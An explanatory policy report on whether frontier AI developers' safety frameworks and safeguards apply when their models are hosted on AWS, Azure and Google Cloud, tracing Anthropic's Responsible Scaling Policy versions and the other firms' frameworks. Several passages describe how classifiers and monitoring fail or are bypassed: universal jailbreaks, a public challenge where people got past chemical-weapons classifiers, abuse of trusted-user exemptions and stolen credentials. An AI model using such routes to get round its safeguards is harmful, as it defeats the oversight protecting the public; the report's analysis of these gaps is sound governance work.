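# Whether frontier developers' safety commitments cover models served through third-party clouds

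## How frontier models are sold through clouds, and what their developers promise

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers of the strongest models rarely give customers a copy. Instead, customers send text to a machine that runs the model and get text back, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's.

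Developers sell this access on their own first-party platforms and through hosts, meaning cloud companies that offer another company's model to their own customers. The main hosts are Amazon Web Services (AWS), through its Amazon Bedrock service; Microsoft, through Foundry on its Azure cloud; and Google Cloud. A bank that already keeps its data with one of these companies can add a frontier model under the same logins, security controls and monthly bill.

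The same developers have published promises about how they will test their models, what safeguards they will apply and what customers may not do. On a first-party platform, who keeps these promises is fairly clear, because one company trains the model, runs it, holds the records and can close an account. When a cloud provider hosts the model, it takes over some of those jobs, and which ones depends on how the two companies have divided the work.

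### Three ways to serve a model through a cloud

The cloud host can run a model's weights inside its own systems. AWS does this for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. It operates the machines and software, and Anthropic's staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure" (the systems that run the trained model), according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the same arrangement for one of Google's two Claude offerings, where Google also governs data handling. AWS hosts OpenAI's models this way too, on Bedrock's own inference engine, and Amazon (2026) tells customers that they need not share data with OpenAI to use them.

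Alternatively, the developer runs the model and the cloud handles login and billing. AWS also sells Claude this way, as Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* states that Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts and answers, while AWS checks identities, controls access and collects payment. The machines mostly belong to AWS, though Anthropic may still run requests elsewhere for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026. A cloud that owns the machines therefore does not necessarily control the model.

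Claude in Microsoft Foundry follows this second pattern. Customers choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates, the first on Azure's infrastructure and the second on its own, although the label "Hosted on Azure" suggests that Microsoft runs the model. In the Azure version, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure, where Anthropic reviews it. Google Cloud also sells an "Anthropic managed" version of Claude alongside the one Google runs itself.

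In the third arrangement, the host sells the model as its own service, under its own licence. OpenAI's models on Azure are the main example. Microsoft markets them as "Direct from Azure" models, which customers buy with "a single license" and "no third-party dependencies", according to *gpt-6.1-sol*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for one of them. Microsoft hosts these models in Azure, apart from OpenAI's own services, and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. The engineering is much like Bedrock's, since the host runs the weights in both cases, but the legal arrangement differs because Microsoft has its own licence to OpenAI's models and sells them under Microsoft's rules.

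Some offerings fall between these patterns. For certain other developers' models, Microsoft runs the model and processes the prompts, but the model's own licence terms govern the customer's use. The company that runs a model is therefore not always the one whose terms apply.

Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data, and to those that must meet American government security standards such as FedRAMP High or the defense department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. As a result, some of the customers with the most sensitive work use the route where Anthropic has the least visibility.

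### Which models are on which clouds

In December 2026 all three clouds sell Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. All three also offer approved customers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, went on general sale in Foundry on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). Bedrock has had the earlier GPT-6 Astra since 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). On 1 December OpenAI (2026) referred to "Astra and our other frontier models" on Bedrock without giving a version number, so it is unclear whether Bedrock has GPT-6.2 Astra.

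The offerings line up as follows. The Anthropic-managed row rests on Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, which promises customers every Claude model at launch.

| Offering | Who runs the model | Leading models on sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Claude Fable 5.2 (only through the Bedrock interface named bedrock-runtime), Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
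| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | All Claude models | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's infrastructure only), Opus 5.5 (either version) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | GPT-6 Astra | Amazon |

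Gemini models on Google Cloud are a simpler case because Google both develops and hosts them. Google's two roles matter more when it hosts Claude, because it is then accountable for another developer's model while keeping a safety policy for its own models.

### Three kinds of promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These documents mostly cover the developer's own decisions about which dangerous abilities to test for and what protection a model needs once it has them. The developer makes these commitments to the public, and a cloud company that hosts the model is not a party to them.

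Deployment safeguards are measures against misuse of a model in service, and some carry over to third-party clouds more easily than others. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so a model that has learned to decline a request will tend to decline it wherever it runs. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block harmful ones. It is separate from the weights, so someone has to install and maintain it wherever the model runs. Monitoring for misuse requires access to records of what customers sent, and vetting customers requires someone who deals with them.

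Anthropic's product line shows how much can depend on safeguards outside a model's weights. When Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, AWS (2026) described its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, as "the same model without those safety classifiers". A host that ran Fable 5 without the classifiers would in effect be selling Mythos 5 to everyone. OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models came to Bedrock in August 2026 for eligible customers only, and Amazon says they are designed so that no one can access prompts or outputs. If nobody can read the traffic, safety presumably depends more on which customers are admitted.

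The developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. It binds a customer only if a contract makes it binding. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS become bound at sign-up, when they accept Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service and Usage Policy alongside the AWS Customer Agreement. If a customer buys from the host alone, the developer's rules apply only if the host passes them on in its own contract, through a clause called a flow-down term.

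### What "covered" can mean

Suppose someone asks whether Anthropic's commitments cover Claude on Bedrock. The question could have four different answers, because it contains four different questions:

1. Does the text include the cloud? A framework may apply to every deployment of a model, or only to the developer's own products, or it may leave the point open.

2. Do the safeguards operate there? This is a matter of engineering. A host can run a developer's classifiers without any published text requiring it, and a text can require classifiers that nobody has switched on.

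3. Who can enforce the rules? Enforcement takes somebody who can notice a breach and somebody who can cut the customer off. Those may be employees of different companies.

4. Can the developer withdraw the model? Withdrawal means taking a model out of service after release, in this case from machines that the developer may not control.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Routine retirement of old models shows, on a small scale, how the answer to the fourth can vary. Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule for retiring Claude models, but Google sets the dates for the version it manages, and they can differ from Anthropic's. Planned retirement is easier than an emergency, in which a developer that had discovered a dangerous flaw would want the model removed within hours.

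### One request, sent directly and through a host

A programmer at a software firm might ask Claude Fable 5.1, on sale since 1 September 2026, to write code that exploits a flaw in a web server. It is hard to tell from one request whether the firm is testing its own defences or attacking somebody else's.

If the firm uses Anthropic's own API, the request goes to Anthropic, whose classifiers can block it. Fable 5.1 is also a Covered Model, a Claude model subject to extra retention, review and access rules on every platform. By default, Anthropic therefore stores the exchange for a time and runs automated checks on it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. The firm has agreed to Anthropic's terms and usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend its account.

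If the firm sends the same request through Bedrock, the request goes to AWS with AWS credentials, and a safeguard can still block it. The firm pays nothing if the block comes before the model starts, but pays for the text produced so far if it comes partway through the answer. AWS explains this in its documentation for the earlier Fable 5 and warns that refusals are much more frequent than on previous Claude models.

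AWS keeps prompts and outputs for human safety review inside its own systems, and using Fable 5.1 does not require sharing them with Anthropic, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, AWS's launch article as reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college. For certain other models, AWS requires customers to turn on a setting that lets it pass data to the developer. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own policies or the model provider's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A firm that uses the model through AWS has its account with AWS and is subject to AWS's terms, which also bind it to Anthropic's rules.

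Anthropic nonetheless says its Covered Model policies "follow the model" onto third-party clouds, and AWS (2026) accepts that they apply wherever the models are offered. Anthropic also says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic", even for customers temporarily exempt from storage. This is compatible with Anthropic's staff having no access to Bedrock's machines, provided the classifiers run inside AWS and AWS staff do the reviewing. But Anthropic then depends on AWS to spot patterns of misuse that build up over weeks and report them to Anthropic.

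A request sent through Foundry carries Azure credentials, but Anthropic runs the model, can block the request and can review what its systems flag. The uncertainty here is about which terms apply. In April 2026, before the Azure-hosted version existed, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whose rules governed the data that Anthropic keeps (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that Anthropic's terms, Microsoft's data protection addendum and commercial agreements between the two companies all played a part, and that the agreements might contain provisions that are not public. AWS similarly applies both its own Service Terms and Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy to Claude Platform on AWS.

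A firm that put the same question to one of OpenAI's models on Azure would deal only with Microsoft, which runs the model and uses its own classifiers to look for breaches of its own Code of Conduct. OpenAI does not get to see the prompt, so Microsoft, not OpenAI, monitors for misuse, whatever OpenAI has promised about doing so.

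## What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has said about partner clouds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, and its promises about other companies' clouds have changed twice. At first, the policy required contracts that held partners to Anthropic's own safety measures. From October 2024, it required Anthropic to document how its most dangerous models would stay protected inside a partner's systems. Since February 2026, it has had no provision specifically for partner clouds, although several general provisions plausibly apply to them.

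| Versions | Provision on partners | Review of partner contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (from September 2023) | Contracts must bind partners to the same or similar safety measures | Anthropic checks that contracts fit the policy |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Anthropic must document how models under ASL-3 meet the standard in a partner's environment | An officer reviews major contracts |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | None specific to partners; Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models | An officer reviews major contracts |

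### Version 1.0: contracts that bind partners

The RSP grades safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. In 2023 Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2, the baseline. It reserved ASL-3, a stronger set of safeguards, for future models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic (2023) required automated detection of misuse at ASL-2. It said that "our distribution partners" were using a classifier on prompts and answers, as Anthropic was in its own app and API. A footnote allowed this tooling to be switched off in very rare cases, which Anthropic would negotiate individually and which had to be extremely low-risk and actively involve its own staff.

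The sentence about partners only described the position in September 2023, so it would not have stopped a partner from dropping the classifier a month later. Anthropic made a firmer promise in a list of procedural commitments, where it said it would ensure that partners follow its safety protocols "when using or licensing Anthropic AI systems". Every distribution contract had to include a mechanism binding the partner's use of the models to "the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic". This applied at all safety levels, so it covered the fairly weak models then on sale as well as dangerous future ones. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 of the policy contain no commitment this strong.

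Even so, the word "similar" in the clause is vague, and it is arguable whether "the partner's use" includes use by the partner's customers, who are the more likely source of misuse. Anthropic's stated aim of responsible scaling "through our entire ecosystem" suggests that it meant to include them. The contracts are private, so outsiders could not check whether any cloud company had signed such terms. Anthropic also said at the start of the document that the commitments did not change its current products, beyond safety practices already in place.

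Version 1.0 also contained plans for ASL-3 models on clouds. Customers or Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days in case of an emergency. A cloud customer could keep them in its own cloud account, which seems a weak safeguard if that customer is the one misusing the model. Automated detection would also extend to partners' internal use of the models. These plans never applied to a released model, because Anthropic replaced version 1.0 before putting any model under ASL-3.

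### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: a duty to document

The criterion headed "Third-party environments" first appeared in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024. Anthropic put it in both halves of ASL-3: the deployment standard, which concerns misuse of a model in service, and the security standard, which concerns theft of the weights. In each, Anthropic must "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The wording is identical in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025. The changelog records no alteration to it in between. (The one change in version 2.2 was to a footnote on insiders, which matters to the later dispute over weights in partners' data centres.)

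Version 2.0 added the new criterion but dropped the old contract clause, and the governance commitments that replaced the procedural list have no equivalent. They do give the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, the new task of reviewing "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. The officer therefore reviews the contract with the cloud company, but the policy no longer specifies what that contract must contain. Version 2.0's changelog, which is nearly two pages long, mentions neither the dropped clause nor the new criterion.

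Anthropic also changed the ASL-2 baseline, which still called for automated detection but no longer referred to partners. The rare exceptions remained in a paragraph about fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own data). In 2023 Anthropic had written that it "would consider" disabling the tooling in such cases, but it now wrote that the tooling "is disabled" in a few cases.

How much is a duty to document worth? It was more than paperwork. A model that needed the ASL-3 deployment standard had to satisfy seven criteria. The first six were:

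1. a convincing map of the ways an attacker could misuse the model;
2. several layers of defence;
3. red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards and fail to get consistent, seriously dangerous help;
4. quick repair of any weakness;
5. monitoring;
6. rules for trusted users.

The seventh criterion covered third-party environments. It required Anthropic to show how models *will meet* the other six criteria on a partner's systems, so a document admitting that they would not meet them there would have failed the test. If Anthropic could not make its case, it had to restrict deployment. The partner's safeguards could differ from Anthropic's own, as long as the models still met the other six criteria.

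The duty did not require the partner to do anything, and Anthropic's power to insist depended on contracts that the public could not see. It also did not require Anthropic to publish the full document; the public was to get a summary. The documentation was to go in a Safeguards Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved and then shared with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

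Outside checking was limited to a review that Anthropic would commission about once a year, covering its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a document about Bedrock existed without checking whether the safeguards on Bedrock worked. The criterion also applied only to ASL-3, so it covered no model on sale for its first seven months.

Anthropic also decided what counted as "good enough." In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it interpreted the deployment standard as requiring it to find the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It rejected a stricter reading that would require safeguards to be 100% effective. A partner's cloud presumably had to meet the same qualitative standard.

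### Reduced safeguards for trusted users

The trusted-users criterion allowed Anthropic to share a version of a model "with reduced safeguards" if it first set rules for who qualified and demonstrated that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The criterion suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring, keeping logs and incident response plans. The red-teaming criterion applied only to generally accessible systems, so Anthropic did not have to meet it for a model shared with trusted users.

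Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how organisations could receive targeted exemptions from some classifier actions once the standard was in force. An organisation needed an established relationship with Anthropic, which checked that it was legitimate, had basic security and had a history of following the usage policy. Anthropic would keep monitoring exempted organisations and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on.

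The ASL-3 standard could therefore apply on a cloud without every customer there being subject to the same filters, because the standard allowed exemptions.

Exemptions are harder to manage on a service like Bedrock, where the host holds the customer's account and records. Anthropic could do its own vetting, rely on the host's, or refuse exemptions there, and the criterion did not specify which. In its safeguards report, Anthropic named abuse of exemptions as a way an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon, though it thought this unlikely. On its own platform, it paid outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, especially those of exempt organisations. On Bedrock, an attacker would steal an AWS credential instead, and AWS would probably be better placed than Anthropic to notice the theft.

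### What Anthropic reported when it activated ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, since it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. The activation report matches measures to each of the deployment criteria, and for third-party environments Anthropic lists four things:

- real-time classifiers that are "consistent across environments";
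- uniform access controls;
- a bug bounty, which pays people to report ways round the safeguards, and threat intelligence, neither of which is tied to one environment;
- offline monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks in all environments, "with some technical implementation differences".

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a dangerous field, because it expected a would-be attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

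This is a fairly direct claim that the main ASL-3 safeguards ran on partner clouds in 2025. It is also some progress, because when version 2.0 came out, Anthropic listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the problems that needed ongoing research. Seven months later, it reported having consistent classifiers.

Consistency matters because the evidence that the safeguards work comes from testing particular classifiers. In one public challenge, 339 people got past an early version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic cautioned that this did not guarantee equal robustness in its deployed classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. The same caution would apply to a host that ran an older or altered classifier. If every platform runs the same classifiers, a test on one is informative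 about the others.

The last item on the list is the weakest. Offline monitoring runs slower, more powerful classifiers over stored traffic to find jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. Rapid response retrains the classifiers on newly discovered attacks, within days or weeks depending on the threat, but an update does not protect a host's customers until it is running on the host's machines. A "technical implementation difference" could matter a great deal in both processes, yet Anthropic does not explain the differences in that entry or name the clouds concerned. The entry also covers only misuse and leaves the protection of weights to the separate security standard.

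Anthropic published its safeguards report with redactions, withholding proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analysis it was still refining. Outsiders can see that Anthropic addressed the criterion, but they cannot see all of the supporting documentation.

### What version 3 took out

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, has no third-party environments criterion. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, also has none in its four main sections, two appendices or changelog. The third parties it mentions are outside reviewers, software suppliers and companies to which Anthropic owes contractual obligations. The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate explanation. No later entry concerns partners.

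Anthropic removed this criterion along with the rest of its ASL-3 list, which included red-teaming and monitoring. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that fixing a list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to set out what kind of safety argument a developer should make. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, reasoning that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. These changes have little to do with clouds. The criterion seems to have been removed as part of a general revision, and the text contains no sign that Anthropic meant to exempt its partners.

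### What is left in version 3.4

The broadest surviving commitment is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must cover "all publicly deployed models" as of a given date, along with certain models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must describe each model's safeguards and discuss how effective they are. The policy makes no exception for models on a partner's cloud. Claude Opus 5.5 is publicly deployed by any ordinary meaning, whether customers reach it through Anthropic or Bedrock. However, the policy does not define "publicly deployed", so it is less clear whether a model sold only to approved customers would count.

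Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures. This rule would apply to a statement that certain classifiers run on every cloud, but the policy does not require Anthropic to make one. The unit of analysis is the model, and a report can discuss a model's safeguards without distinguishing between the platforms it runs on.

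Two features of the policy could make cloud arrangements harder to see. Anthropic may redact material to honour "contractual obligations with third parties", which might well include confidentiality terms with a cloud company. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. A report's coverage date can fall up to 30 days before publication, so a recent change on one cloud might not appear until the next report, months later.

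The second surviving provision is a plan to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic lists measures including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, controlled exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It says the specifics may change but the measures will stay "equally or more robust". This plan also has no exception for clouds. According to a footnote, the plans in that part of the policy are an overview of commitments made elsewhere and should not be read as adding to them.

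The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Version 2.2 described these as "i.e., deployment partnerships", while versions 3.0 and 3.4 say "e.g., deployment partnerships", so the review now covers other major contracts too, though deals with clouds remain the stated example. The standard for the review has changed more. In 2023 the reviewer could check whether a contract bound the partner to similar safety measures. Under version 2.2 the officer could check whether the deal would let Anthropic meet the third-party criterion. Today the officer has to work out what a general policy implies for a particular cloud, and Anthropic is not obliged to publish the answer.

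### Covered by default, or a duty lost?

One reading of version 3.4 is that it now covers partner clouds by default. The Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, and the plan to maintain ASL-3 protections is not limited to Anthropic's own platforms. The best argument for this reading is that, by Anthropic's own account, those protections included consistent classifiers across environments in May 2025. If Anthropic later let a partner run the same dangerous model without those classifiers, it would be hard to say that Anthropic had maintained or improved on the protections. The Covered Model rules, which Anthropic says also apply to the model on third-party clouds, support the same reading, though they are not part of the RSP.

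But the earlier versions were general too. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 applied to any model that needed it, wherever it ran, and Anthropic still added a criterion for partners with different safeguards. This suggests Anthropic thought a general standard might fail in partner environments unless someone checked.

The other reading, that Anthropic dropped an explicit duty, is plainly right as a matter of text. If Anthropic had written a Safeguards Report in 2025 that described the classifiers on its own API but never addressed Bedrock, it would have breached version 2.2, and an employee could have reported the breach through the policy's own channels. A Risk Report with the same omission could probably comply with version 3.4, provided it described the model's safeguards accurately in general.

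The loss is limited, though. The old duty covered only models under ASL-3, and the full documentation stayed inside the company. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at least twice a year, and they cover weaker models too. An outside reviewer may also see nearly everything Anthropic redacts, although the policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances, such as when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

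Both readings seem to be correct. The policy still covers models on partner clouds, but Anthropic no longer has to show separately that its safeguards hold there. A stronger duty would require each public Risk Report to state where a safeguard on a partner's cloud differs from Anthropic's own, with the specificity of the old criterion.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period from the February report to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. These chats were not customers' requests on a partner's cloud, so they are not evidence that any host left the classifiers off. The episode does show that Anthropic will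 disclose an embarrassing gap in a Risk Report, and that a gap can last eleven months, starting in the month Anthropic announced the safeguard. Anthropic would need a host's help even to find such a gap on a service that the host runs.

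## What the frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon say about partner clouds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "undertake to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". Microsoft traces its framework to these commitments, and Amazon calls its own consistent with them. OpenAI and Google had each published a first version of their frameworks shortly before the summit.

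The scope of the promise depends on the word "their". GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model on any reading, but it is unclear whether it is also one of Amazon's "models and systems" when AWS runs it on Bedrock and sells access to it. The summit's definition of frontier AI doesn't settle this, because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of who built it. The definition covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

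The commitments can fairly be read as covering models that a company hosts but did not build. The signatories promised to manage risks when deploying models as well as when developing them, and Bedrock is a system that Amazon deploys. But the word "their" in the commitments could mean only the models a company built, and each company wrote its own framework, so each could choose which reading to follow. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all chose the narrower one, with one small exception at Microsoft.

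The frameworks are broader for each company's own models. They mostly cover any release to outside customers, which would include one through another company's cloud. None has a provision like the one Anthropic had until February 2026, which required Anthropic to document how its safeguards would hold up on a partner's systems.

### What each company must do before a release

The big developers' frameworks share two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as expert-level knowledge of biology that would help someone make a weapon. If it does, the developer judges whether safeguards make the model safe enough to release.

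The first test has much the same result on every cloud, but the second judgement can vary between clouds because it depends partly on safeguards outside the model's weights.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own method for tracking abilities that create new risks of severe harm. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. (Microsoft's framework has the same title.) The older document "remains the foundation", according to OpenAI (2026), but the newer one is more explicit about scope. Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It must record why it considers the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding, drawing on recommendations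 from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google must assess a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches one, Google must also write a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify.

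Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but is still working out criteria for them. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or lower. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

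Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, Amazon will not release it without safeguards, which may include filtering prompts and answers and training the model to resist malicious fine-tuning. Amazon tests the model again with the safeguards in place, and senior leadership decides whether to release it.

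Each company therefore decides about its own releases, and none of the four texts gives a cloud partner a part in the decision.

### A developer's own models on somebody else's cloud

Google has the clearest definition of deployment. It defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". This would include both a cloud company that received Gemini to sell to its own customers and the customers themselves, so Google doesn't need to name resellers or hosts.

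However, Google assesses each model rather than each host. It must do an assessment before the first external deployment, and another only for a later version with meaningful new abilities that could undermine its earlier reasoning. Adding a host for the same model would not require a new assessment. Google can consider "the scope of the deployment" when it judges the remaining risk, but this mainly refers to size, since Google contrasts small private releases with large public ones. The size of a deployment does not show how well the host monitors it.

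OpenAI's framework is more ambiguous. Its processes apply to "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally", and in some cases to models it uses internally. The framework names no cloud partner and does not define external deployment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Microsoft has deployed a GPT model that Microsoft runs on Azure. This matters little for models that OpenAI also sells directly. OpenAI has deployed those externally, so the framework covers them, and nothing in the text exempts the copies on Azure and Bedrock. It is less clear whether the framework would cover a model that OpenAI released only through a host.

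OpenAI comes closest to mentioning clouds when it promises safeguards that take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". Sales through AWS and Microsoft are surely part of that strategy. An OpenAI employee could reasonably cite this phrase and ask what the company had done about safeguards on Bedrock, but OpenAI would not have to publish a separate answer.

Some of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework also depend on information that stays with the hosts. OpenAI relies on classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, among other things, to decide whether a released model needs more protection. But OpenAI doesn't receive customers' prompts from Azure, and Bedrock customers don't have to share theirs. The problem is worst for harmful manipulation, such as running a covert influence campaign with a model, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release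 may address this risk better than testing beforehand. On Azure, most of that monitoring falls to Microsoft, but OpenAI's framework doesn't assign Microsoft any task.

Microsoft mostly assumes that its models will run on its own machines. It bases its security measures on the fact that it "operates the infrastructure" where it trains and deploys them, but it promises to adapt those measures to how it makes a model available. It also shares information about performance and responsible use with "external system developers and deployers", which could include another cloud company. The other three offer less to the companies that might serve their models, but Microsoft doesn't require the recipients of this information to do anything.

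Amazon uses "publicly deployed" in some places and "deploy" in others, and defines neither. Selling a model through another company's cloud would count as deployment in the ordinary sense, and probably as public deployment if any customer could sign up.

### Other companies' models on a host's cloud

Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. This wording does not cover Claude and GPT models on Bedrock.

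This does not look like an oversight. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its statement for the UK summit, describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI. When the organisers asked how it would decide whether an increasingly capable model was safe to deploy, Amazon wrote only about Titan, its own family of models at the time, but its answer about monitoring for misuse covered Bedrock customers generally. It said it could suspend a customer who kept using the service in ways that might violate a third-party developer's policies, and that it might give those developers aggregated, anonymised data from its classifiers.

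Amazon makes the same distinction in its later entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It again calls itself a developer and a deployer, and it applies its safety framework to Nova, its current model family. So Amazon tests its own models for dangerous abilities, but it watches for misuse of other developers' models as well.

A few plans in Amazon's framework are general enough to help with hosted models. Its threat teams are working on ways to track how advanced attackers try to bypass the security of AI models, and Amazon intends to share threat patterns with other developers through industry bodies. These plans don't require Amazon to act when a model on Bedrock turns out to be dangerous.

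Microsoft's earlier wording was looser. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the company ran an initial assessment on any model that its teams were optimising for frontier abilities or that it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities". Read literally, this could have covered a GPT model on Azure. But the framework also described its subject as "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", which suggests that it did not.

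In February 2026 Microsoft replaced that test. The assessment now applies to any model within the scope of frontier AI laws, and to models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes. "Any model" could still include Claude, because those laws impose obligations on Anthropic. But Microsoft states twice in an appendix that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with the wider reading.

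Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the changes to its framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, Microsoft never assessed hosted models under the framework, and the revision made that limit easier to see without dropping a duty.

The exception for fine-tuning is narrow. Microsoft must assess another company's model if it trains the model further using more than a third of the computing that went into the original, so hosting alone never triggers the requirement. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, the further training would have to exceed 10^26 operations, far more than ordinary customisation needs. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 operations, which gives a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth of the one in the example. Microsoft's rule would therefore be stricter if the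 developer kept its training figure secret.

Microsoft also has a broader Responsible AI Standard, but it does not clearly cover Claude in Foundry either. One chapter applies to technology that Microsoft builds, including the Foundry platform. Another, new this year, applies to third-party *applications* that Microsoft deploys. A third-party *model* in Foundry's catalogue falls into neither category, although the platform rules may still protect the people who use it there.

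Under this limit, MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model that Microsoft built and put into public preview in August 2026, counts as first-party. OpenAI's most advanced models in Foundry do not, even though Microsoft runs them and sells them under its own licence.

Google's framework also covers only its own models. Its glossary defines frontier models as those whose abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", where "other" implies that the frontier models are Google's too, and the rest of the document is about "our models". A Claude model on Google Cloud matters only as a point of comparison. When Google judges the risk of releasing a model, it may consider whether a non-Google model with similar abilities is already public with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds less risk. The framework makes no exception for rival models that Google itself sells,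 so poor safeguards on a hosted model could, in principle, help justify a riskier release of Gemini. There is no sign that Google has reasoned this way.

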